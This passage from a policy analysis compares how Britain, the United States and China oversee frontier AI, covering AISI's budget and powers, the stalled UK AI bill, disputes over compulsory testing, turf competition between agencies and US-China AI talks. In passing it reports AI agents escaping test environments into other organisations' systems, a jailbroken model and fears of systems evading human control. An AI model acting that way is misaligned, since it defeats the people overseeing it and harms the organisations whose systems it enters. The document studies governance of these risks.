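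Whether anyone can act therefore depends on a search function, an advertisement or a stray address, and hardly at all on how dangerous the instructions are. China's registration rules have a similar defect, because they select models by their influence on public opinion. Unlike in Britain, though, the regulator in China sees a public chatbot before it launches.

### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

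The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the FCA joined the following year. The forum is voluntary and has a small staff, and each member keeps its powers and makes its own decisions. Members share research, plan work together and try not to give companies contradictory instructions.

The regulators have had some success where their responsibilities overlap. Privacy and competition law can conflict, because a company that stops sharing data about its users may protect their privacy but also shut out its rivals. In 2021 the CMA and the ICO published a joint statement on how to reconcile the two, and they worked together on Google's plan to remove from Chrome the third-party cookies that advertisers use to track people. From April 2024 the forum also ran a one-year pilot in which a company with a question for several regulators could get one combined,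 informal answer.

The forum is useful to a developer who wants to know how privacy and consumer law apply to a chatbot, but it gives its four members no new powers, so it cannot help with a dangerous model that falls outside all their remits. It cannot overrule a member or decide which one takes a case, and AISI does not belong to it. The human rights committee concluded that, even with the forum, no single body coordinates the regulation of AI.

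Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has proposed an AI law, goes further in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, arguing that many regulators that know their own fields but not AI "look like no competent regulator at all". This criticism is too harsh on the ICO, which has worked on AI for years, but fair about frontier models, which none of the regulators has a duty to understand.

The regulators do not seem eager to take on the job. Computer Weekly reports that when the human rights committee questioned some of them in February 2026, they warned that new legal powers would not be enough and that they needed more money and closer cooperation. Agencies seeking new responsibilities usually say they are ready, rather than listing what they would need first.

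### The AI bill that has not appeared

A law could assign the job that no body currently has. In the King's Speech of July 17, 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for companies developing "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". That November, Kyle said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. The bill would have targeted only a handful of developers.

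No bill followed. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that they wanted a broader bill, which would take at least another year. A broader bill would also have to deal with copyright, which musicians and AI companies were already fighting over bitterly. Neither reason for the delay involves rivalry between British agencies.

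Pressure for legislation grew during 2026. In a House of Lords debate in June, one peer wanted a cross-party committee of both Houses to examine proposals for a bill (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). At an event in Parliament on September 7, speakers called for licences for advanced AI and a legal basis for AISI (Figueiredo, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, 2026).

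The human rights committee published its report a week later, after more than a year of work. It recommended a single regulator with a legal basis and the power to write codes of practice and punish companies. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee also proposed prohibiting the development of very powerful systems, including superintelligence, if they risked causing widespread and very serious harm, for instance by evading human control.

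Taken seriously, that would be one of the strictest AI laws anywhere. Somebody would also have to decide which systems could evade control, probably before they were finished, and AISI is the only British body with much practice at judging this. The committee lists regulators' lack of technical expertise among the problems with the present system. A new regulator would lack that expertise too at first, unless it borrowed AISI's people or relied on its tests.

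Ministers' statements went back and forth over the next few months. In August Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider compulsory testing if it seemed likely to help. By late September he was emphasising defence. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reports his view that testing was not enough. Byrne had apparently heard that Narayan had written to Cabinet colleagues about regulation. Narayan (2026) denied this in a letter of September 23, but said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

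On October 12 the Chinese news site TMTPost reported that the British government was drawing up plans to make frontier developers submit safety reports and accept monitoring, and that Narayan had warned ministers were ready to legislate (*英国政府拟强制前沿人工智能企业报告安全风险并接受监测*). If the report was accurate, ministers had changed their minds, or at least their timetable, within eight weeks.

### Burnham's plan and the dispute over compulsory testing

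On November 30 Burnham put international agreement first. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency:

- People can control AI, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
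- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. There they could watch a company use AI to build its next model, which no British regulator can do at present. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and is offering to evaluate companies' models. Burnham also "asked" the companies to be transparent, as existing law allowed him to do little more than ask.

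Burnham chairs the new Cabinet committee, which is responsible for unlocking the opportunities of AI and managing it safely. Such a committee can settle disputes between departments because ministers have to support its decisions in public. It could finally decide whether there will be a bill and which department will write it. But Parliament made the ICO, Ofcom, the CMA and the FCA largely independent of ministers, so the committee cannot tell them to investigate a model. It also cannot give them or AISI new legal powers.

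It might also have to settle who inside government leads on AI. Narayan became AI minister at DSIT in September 2025 but was writing from the Cabinet Office a year later, while AISI's website still listed the institute as part of DSIT. The website may be out of date, or the minister may have moved without the institute. There is too little public evidence to call this a victory for the Cabinet Office.

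Within a week, the committee faced its first difficult subject, independent testing of advanced models. On December 5 Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said developers should let independent researchers examine these models, including open-weight ones, before release. Metreweli compared this to the safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with the more than £2 trillion spent annually on AI worldwide. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

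Reynolds argued that most frontier models come from the United States and China, so a British law could do little to slow them and might leave Britain without the technology it needs to defend itself. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear.

Reynolds's warning has some force, but it is much more convincing about a law that let officials hold up a release for months than about one that required testing. Britain is a medium-sized market, and a developer facing an expensive British test might launch there later or not at all. British companies would lose the product, and British defenders might lose a tool that attackers could still get elsewhere. But Metreweli had asked for tests before release, which need not slow development much. Many of the same developers already submit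 their models to AISI voluntarily, so a law requiring them to do so would add little to their work. Since August 2026 the European Union has also been able to enforce testing and transparency duties on the most capable models. If Britain copied those duties, a company that already sold in the EU would have little reason to leave.

Burnham's approach fits Reynolds's argument fairly well. If every G20 country required independent checks, no country would lose access by requiring them. But the G20 makes political commitments it cannot enforce. The Trump administration, which has told its own testing center to resist foreign regulation of American technology, may also object. Even a successful compact would need national laws to bind a company that refused, so Britain might negotiate for a year and then face the same decision. Business Quarter notes that Burnham has kept open the possibility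 of acting sooner.

Metreweli and Reynolds disagreed openly about whether Britain should fill the gap at all, but they competed little for the work. Metreweli did not ask for MI6 to test the models, and Reynolds did not claim the job for the business department. The government is not about to fill the gap by another route either. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Burnham has promised to pass, would put stricter duties on hospitals, energy companies, data centres and IT suppliers, and make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. As the Prime Minister's Office describes it, the bill protects the likely targets of an AI-enabled attack and does not require developers to have their models tested.

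### Whether AISI should have legal powers

Those who want AISI to stay out of regulation can argue that its access to models, like the American center's, may depend on its having no power to punish anyone. AISI can also report flaws more freely if it has never approved a model, because a regulator that had licensed one would be admitting its own mistake each time it found a new flaw. Engineers may also prefer research to enforcement, and AISI has to compete for them with companies that pay far more.

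The case for legal powers is that the voluntary system depends on companies continuing to cooperate. AISI's access was poor in early 2024 and could become poor again, perhaps after a change of management at one developer or under pressure from Washington. A voluntary system also works least well with a company that has something to hide. And if AISI finds a serious danger, it can't report it to anyone with the power to stop the release.

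The two positions conflict less if the law separates the right to see a model from the power to punish. British aviation already separates investigation from regulation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can legally demand evidence but cannot fine an airline, and the Civil Aviation Authority is the regulator. The branch publishes recommendations, and recipients must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal.

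A similar law could give AISI the right to test any frontier model before its release in Britain and require developers to respond to its findings. Companies that already cooperate would notice little change, and they would know that less careful competitors faced the same test. They could no longer withdraw, though, and some of them probably value that option. Safety recommendations also work in aviation partly because a regulator can ground the aircraft if an airline ignores them. Parliament would still have to choose a regulator to enforce recommendations on frontier models, and the existing regulators are not seeking that role.

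## Whether turf competition explains the differences in oversight

Britain spends several times as much as the United States on its public body for testing frontier models, but British officials have no general power to keep a model off the market. American officials kept one off the market in June 2026, and their own testing center had little influence on the decision. A government's ability to test models therefore does not reliably show how strictly it regulates them, and an explanation of the differences between the three countries has to cover both testing ability and strictness.

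### Money, staff and access

The two published figures for the American center's budget, $10 million and about $15 million, differ mainly because of its technology loan. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger budget for the center, gets the higher figure by spreading the loan over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Fiscal year 2026 ended on September 30, so the $10 million a year that ABC News reported in November may describe the center's budget after the loan period.

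Despite their difference, the two ratios imply similar budgets for Britain's AISI. Transformer's "almost six times" implies a little under $90 million if the center has $15 million, and ABC News's one-eighth implies $80 million if the center has $10 million. The £80 million that the head of MI6 mentioned in December would be about $104 million at $1.30 to the pound, so it may cover a later year or include money that the American reports left out.

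The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does. That looks too high, since American federal spending is only around four times British government spending. It would also be a strange target, because the two bodies test many of the same models and a test isn't more expensive in a larger country.

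Gold puts the American center's staff at roughly 30 and AISI's at three times as many. AISI therefore has nearly twice as much money per employee, some of which can go to computing power and outside research. The Institute for Progress estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. Thirty such employees would cost $10.5 million, slightly more than the center's regular appropriation, before any spending on computing. That total is rough because it applies one senior salary to everybody, but it suggests that the loan covered much of the center's work beyond staffing.

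The same think tank estimates that a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The White House had asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, in a budget prepared before Mythos appeared. The $84 million is close to AISI's budget partly because the think tank checked its staffing estimates against AISI's, so the similarity is not independent evidence that AISI is the right size.

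| | US center (CAISSI) | UK AISI | Chinese research institutes | China's CAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million; about $15 million with the loan | About $80–105 million | Unknown | Unknown for model testing |
| Staff | About 30 | More than 90 | Unknown | Unknown for model testing |
| Computing power | No public figure | No comparable figure | Unknown | Unknown |
| Access before release | Voluntary agreements with five American developers | Voluntary, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Little sign of regular access | Test accounts for public chatbots |
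| Published evaluations | Stopped in June 2026, with at least one exception | Yes | Some, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory's | Lists of approved services only |
| Findings credited in the documents for GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos | None | Several | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the last row gives much evidence of the quality of anybody's work, and it covers two developers in one summer. Transformer concludes that AISI routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government bodies overlook. That may well be right, but AISI and the American center have an agreement to share research and testing, so AISI may have received credit for some joint work. The White House had also told the center to stop communicating with the public, which gave the center a reason to stay out of a company's launch documents.

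The table leaves out the classified American work. Nobody outside government can say how many people at the NSA or the Energy Department test models, what they spend or what they have found. Those agencies and the center together could easily have more capacity than AISI. But security agencies do not automatically get access to models. According to the Institute for Progress, CISA still did not have Mythos weeks after its release, although the June order later made CISA a co-leader of the government's hacking benchmark.

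China is even harder to compare. Its institutes may have large budgets for AI research, but public sources don't separate out spending on tests for extreme risks. The CAC requires more tests than the American or British government, but developers run most of them themselves. A count of Chinese tests would therefore greatly overstate what Chinese officials know about dangerous capabilities.

Turf competition cannot have created the gap between the American and British budgets. Britain's AISI began in 2023 with far more money, and the worst of the fighting in Washington came in the spring of 2026. The fighting did limit the use of the American center's existing expertise, by silencing the center and keeping it out of meetings.

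### Whether the agency changed before the rules did

If competition between agencies drives oversight, the rules should change after an agency gains or loses the job. The table shows the order of events in ten episodes.

| Episode | What changed for oversight | When the agency changed |
|---|---|---|
| China's rule on recommendation algorithms, 2021 | First binding duties | Before: the CAC had acted against news apps since 2018 |
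| China's generative AI rules, 2023 | Lighter duties in the final text | At the same time: six bodies joined the CAC |
| China's safety frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | Guidance names weapons and loss of control | No change |
| China's AI ethics rules, 2026 | Reviews of risky AI research | After: the science ministry had pushed for reviews before the industry ministry took over |
| AISI's change of name, 2025 | More work on crime, none on bias | No change |
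| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Voluntary review of models that are good at hacking | At the same time: the NSA, Treasury and CISA took the lead |
| Cut in that order's review period | 30 days instead of 90 | No change |
| End of the US center's public reports, June 2026 | Less public information | Before, by about a week |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Two models off the market | At the same time: the export bureau acted on a model for the first time |
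| The August framework for that review | "National security risks", not only hacking | No known change |

The agency in charge changed first in only two of the ten episodes. In one of those, the center stopped publishing its reports, which reduced what the public knew about models but did not change what developers had to do. In four episodes the rules or instructions changed while the same agencies stayed in charge, which turf competition doesn't explain. A minister gave AISI its new remit, and the president decided on the shorter American review after pressure from his advisers and from companies.

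The three simultaneous changes may have common causes, and the generative AI rules are probably an example. The lighter duties and the signature of the economic planning commission (NDRC) could both follow from the reassessment that Sheehan says China's leaders made after ChatGPT appeared, in which case neither caused the other.

The June order's narrow scope seems to have come slightly before the choice of agencies, because officials were treating Mythos as a cyber problem before they had settled who should handle it. The cyber agencies may have only preserved that scope.

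The export controls are the hardest case to explain by turf competition. On the president's instructions, the Commerce Department used its own legal power to do what a rival agency, the NSA, wanted, which a department defending its turf does not usually do.

### What the rival explanations predict

If leaders' preferences explain the differences in oversight, requirements should change when a leader changes their mind, whichever agency is in charge. The cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 fits this closely. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that David Sacks, whose call had helped to postpone the order, dropped his opposition once the review was shorter. Although the three lead agencies had gained the job, Sacks, a former adviser without a department, still had more influence than they did over how much they could ask of developers.

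The president's preference can be used to explain nearly any decision. On November 19 Trump said he opposed strong regulation meant to control AI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Five months earlier his commerce secretary, on his instructions, had forced two models offline. If both the statement and the order count as evidence of his preference, that preference predicts very little. It is useful as an explanation only when it is known before the decision, as it was when Trump called off the May signing.

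EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, by contrast, used the same meeting in Shenzhen to call on both countries to address AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. He had said much the same in July, but no Chinese agency has required developers to test for these dangers before release. The public record is consistent with two explanations. No ministry may have clear responsibility for turning Xi's wishes into a rule, or Xi may care more about growth and regard his statements mainly as diplomacy.

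If company lobbying rather than turf competition explained the differences, the most expensive duties would shrink and the industry's preferred agency would get the work. China's training-data duties and the American review period did shrink. But much of the American industry wanted the Commerce Department's center as its main contact, and got the NSA, the Treasury and CISA instead. Lobbying by the affected companies also can't explain the restrictions on Fable or the delay of GPT-5.6, since Anthropic and OpenAI publicly objected to them.

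The Fable case shows that a company can make oversight stricter for another company. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its own AI services, reported the jailbreak to the government. There is no good evidence that Amazon wanted the models withdrawn, but a theory in which companies only push for looser rules would leave out its role.

Sudden advances in capability explain the timing of oversight better than anything else. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Britain announced its taskforce and China published its draft generative AI rules. The American institute followed in November. Mythos then led to an American order within eight weeks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that this kind of policy moves in "punctuated equilibria", with long quiet periods and then a burst of activity after something frightens people.

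The three countries responded differently to the same shock. In 2023 China wrote binding rules, while Britain and the United States set up bodies to test models. In 2026 the United States stopped two models and delayed a third, but Britain was still arguing in December about whether to require tests, and China had no known compulsory test of a model's hacking ability. If AI capability alone determined oversight, the three systems should have been more alike by then.

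Some of the difference exists simply because Anthropic and OpenAI are American, so Washington, unlike London, could stop their models at the source. China's most capable developers mostly publish their models openly, so its officials faced a different problem. Agencies' existing powers also mattered, as the CAC's registry did in 2023. An agency can use such powers to shape a government's response without competing with other agencies, and much of what looks like turf competition in the record may be ordinary specialisation.

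The American response to the escapes of July 2026 is a better test, because the president was the same and the danger was new. After AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, Trump asked the leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, ABC News reports, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. The earlier order on hacking gave named agencies 60 days to build a test. Several agencies also had an established claim to deal with hacking, while no American agency was responsible for models that escape human control.

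That comparison gives some support to the view that oversight follows existing jurisdictions, but it isn't decisive, because the August framework already existed by September and could cover some of the same danger. Trump may also have been less willing to burden companies in September than in June. And agencies that leave a new danger alone are avoiding work, which fits James Q. Wilson's account of turf much better than the popular view that officials seek as much power as they can.

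The last rival explanation is competition between the United States and China. If it explained the differences in oversight, rules would depend on nationality, and governments would strongly resist anything that might slow their own industry. Both appear in the American record. The June letter barred even harmless foreign nationals from using a model that officials said was unsafe, but left Americans free to use it. The American center broke its silence at least once, for a report on a Chinese model. In China, leaders wanted to help developers catch up in 2023 partly because of American chip controls.

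The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think there would be talks with China about AI if China were ahead. On this view, being ahead allows a country to adopt safety measures.

Rivalry with China, however, pushed American policy toward both looser and tighter control within about three weeks. In May, Trump postponed the order partly because he feared for America's lead. In June, officials removed two of America's best models from the market partly because they feared China would use them. Rivalry explains why officials cared so much in each case, but someone still had to decide which fear mattered more. It also doesn't determine which American agency should do the testing, and it has little to do with Britain's failure to pass a law.

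Each of the five explanations therefore does best on a different question:

| Explanation | What it predicts that turf does not | Where it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's preference | Rules change while agencies stay the same | The 30-day review; AISI's new remit | Trump's general dislike of regulation did not predict the export controls |
| Company lobbying | Costly duties shrink under any agency | China's final 2023 rules; the 30-day review | Companies did not get the tester they preferred |
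| Advance in capability | Different governments act at about the same time | 2023; the speed of the American response to Mythos | The three governments did very different things |
| US–China rivalry | Rules depend on nationality | The ban on foreign users | It supported both looser and stricter rules |
| Turf competition | | Who tests; who may publish; each ministry's role in China's 2023 rules | How much developers have to do |

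Turf competition explains a result most convincingly when no leader or company had much reason to want it. The end of the American center's public reports is one example, since there is no public sign that Trump cared about them. The supervisory duties that several ministries gained in China's 2023 rules are another.

Security worries in Washington and tidy drafting in Beijing could explain even these two changes. The changes weren't trivial, but they were much smaller than the removal of a model from the market. Competition between agencies seems to have affected who did the work and what others could learn from it more than how much governments demanded of developers.

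### How far the evidence can be trusted

Most inside accounts from Washington come from anonymous participants. Gold spoke to current and former officials, policy experts and people in the industry, many of them unnamed, and the Associated Press relied on two former officials for its account of the center's new reporting lines. Such sources are often well informed, but they tend to belong to one side, and people who have lost an argument have more reason to talk to a journalist than people who have won. Disagreements that agencies settle amicably are also unlikely to be reported. The press record therefore probably makes turf fights look more common than they are.

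Some of the most useful analysts also have a position. The Institute for Progress is asking Congress to spend more on the center. Transformer, whose article argues for a stronger center, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that supports much AI safety work. Their budget figures match those in news reports, so their positions are less of a concern for the figures than for their judgement that the center has been badly treated.

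The cases are also few and not independent of one another. The June order, the end of the center's reports and the first export controls on a model all happened within eleven days, under one president and with many of the same people involved, so they are closer to one episode than to three. Nobody can estimate how much each of the five explanations contributed, because there are only ten episodes and several explanations are true at once in most of them. We can only identify cases in which an explanation clearly fails.

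Secrecy about the American threshold, the August framework and the CAC's rejections hides some of the changes that would matter most. The table above lists events in the order they became public, which may not be the order in which officials made the decisions.

The problem is worse for China, because outsiders usually see only the final text and the list of signatories. Sheehan warns that these turf wars are hard to read from outside. He calls parts of his own account informed speculation, and much of it rests on what people told him. The lack of leaks also makes China look calmer than Washington, but Chinese agencies may have had a fierce fight of their own over the 2023 rules that nobody has described.

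Britain has more open records than China, but few of its AI episodes involved agencies competing for the same responsibility. The British case mostly shows that a gap in oversight can persist without a turf war. It can't show how a turf war over AI would affect British oversight.

### Finding someone to talk to

Divided responsibility also makes it harder for governments to discuss AI safety with each other, because each has to decide who speaks for it. The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side. Sheehan believes that the Commerce Department also attended. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, which also included officials from the science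 and industry ministries, the NDRC, the CAC and the party's foreign affairs commission.

Asia Society argues that the Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president mainly because diplomats and security generalists ran them, rather than institutions that understood frontier models and had authority over them. This probably overstates the point, since a new administration that disliked its predecessor's AI policy could have dropped a technical dialogue just as easily. The only concrete AI agreement between the United States and China from that period, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, came from the presidents themselves in November 2024.

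Trying to match the agencies by subject makes the argument about counterparts more persuasive. The table attempts this using accounts from the Asia Society and Sheehan.

| Subject | United States | China | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests | No agency | CAC | The CAC has no American equivalent and little experience of technical talks with foreign officials |
| Evaluation methods | CAISSI | CnAISDA and its members | One is an agency and the other a loose network without power |
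| Hacking | NSA | State security and police ministries | Each side suspects the other's agencies of attacking it |
| Nuclear misuse | Energy Department | No clear owner of AI testing | The American tests are secret |
| Arms control | State Department's arms control bureau | Foreign ministry's arms control department | Neither controls commercial releases |

Evaluation methods look like the easiest subject for cooperation between the United States and China, but the American center is an awkward partner because it also publishes unflattering assessments of Chinese models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading member of the Chinese network, is on an American trade blacklist. Asia Society thinks biological, chemical and nuclear misuse might be a more practical starting point, since neither government wants such knowledge to spread to others. It doubts that hacking would be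 a practical one, given how often Washington accuses Beijing of it.

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. China's foreign ministry confirmed this the following week, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*, but Asia Society noted in July that Washington had still not issued a matching statement. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Bessent would lead for the United States and that China would need about a month of internal consultation to decide which ministries should send officials. A month is not long by diplomatic standards, but the consultation suggests that nobody in Beijing was the obvious choice.

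Both governments avoided the problem by using their trade negotiators. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, and Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) describes the meeting as focused on both subjects. The American trade official Jamieson Greer also took part, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within these trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and He apparently led the dialogue, though neither government named separate leaders for the AI part.

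The choice makes sense if the aim is to find people with authority. Bessent is close to Trump, and his department co-leads the American benchmark. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo and used to run the NDRC, which his protégé now heads. But neither is an expert on frontier models, and Bessent does not control everything China wants to discuss. The Daily Signal reported that when CNBC asked him about sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, he said he did not know about the approvals and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department.

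During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the presidents agreed to make the dialogue a standing one and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says the next round would be in November, which implies that the New York talks were the first. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

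The U.S. and Chinese governments had not announced a date for their November AI talks by November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen two days later. BigGo Finance reports that Trump told NBC they both wanted "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm meeting with no progress on chips. By early December, there was no clear public sign that the November talks had taken place.

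Mistrust alone could explain the slow pace. Asia Society itself calls mistrust and strategic competition fundamental, and two governments that wanted an agreement badly enough could appoint anyone they liked. Divided responsibility is likely to do the most harm in the incident channel. EconoTimes notes that neither side has said who will staff it, which incidents it covers or what should happen after an alert. If an American model broke into a Chinese network, the person answering Beijing's message would need to know quickly whether it was an accident or an intelligence operation. The testing center in Washington might recognise an escaped model, but only the intelligence agencies would know whether they had sent it.
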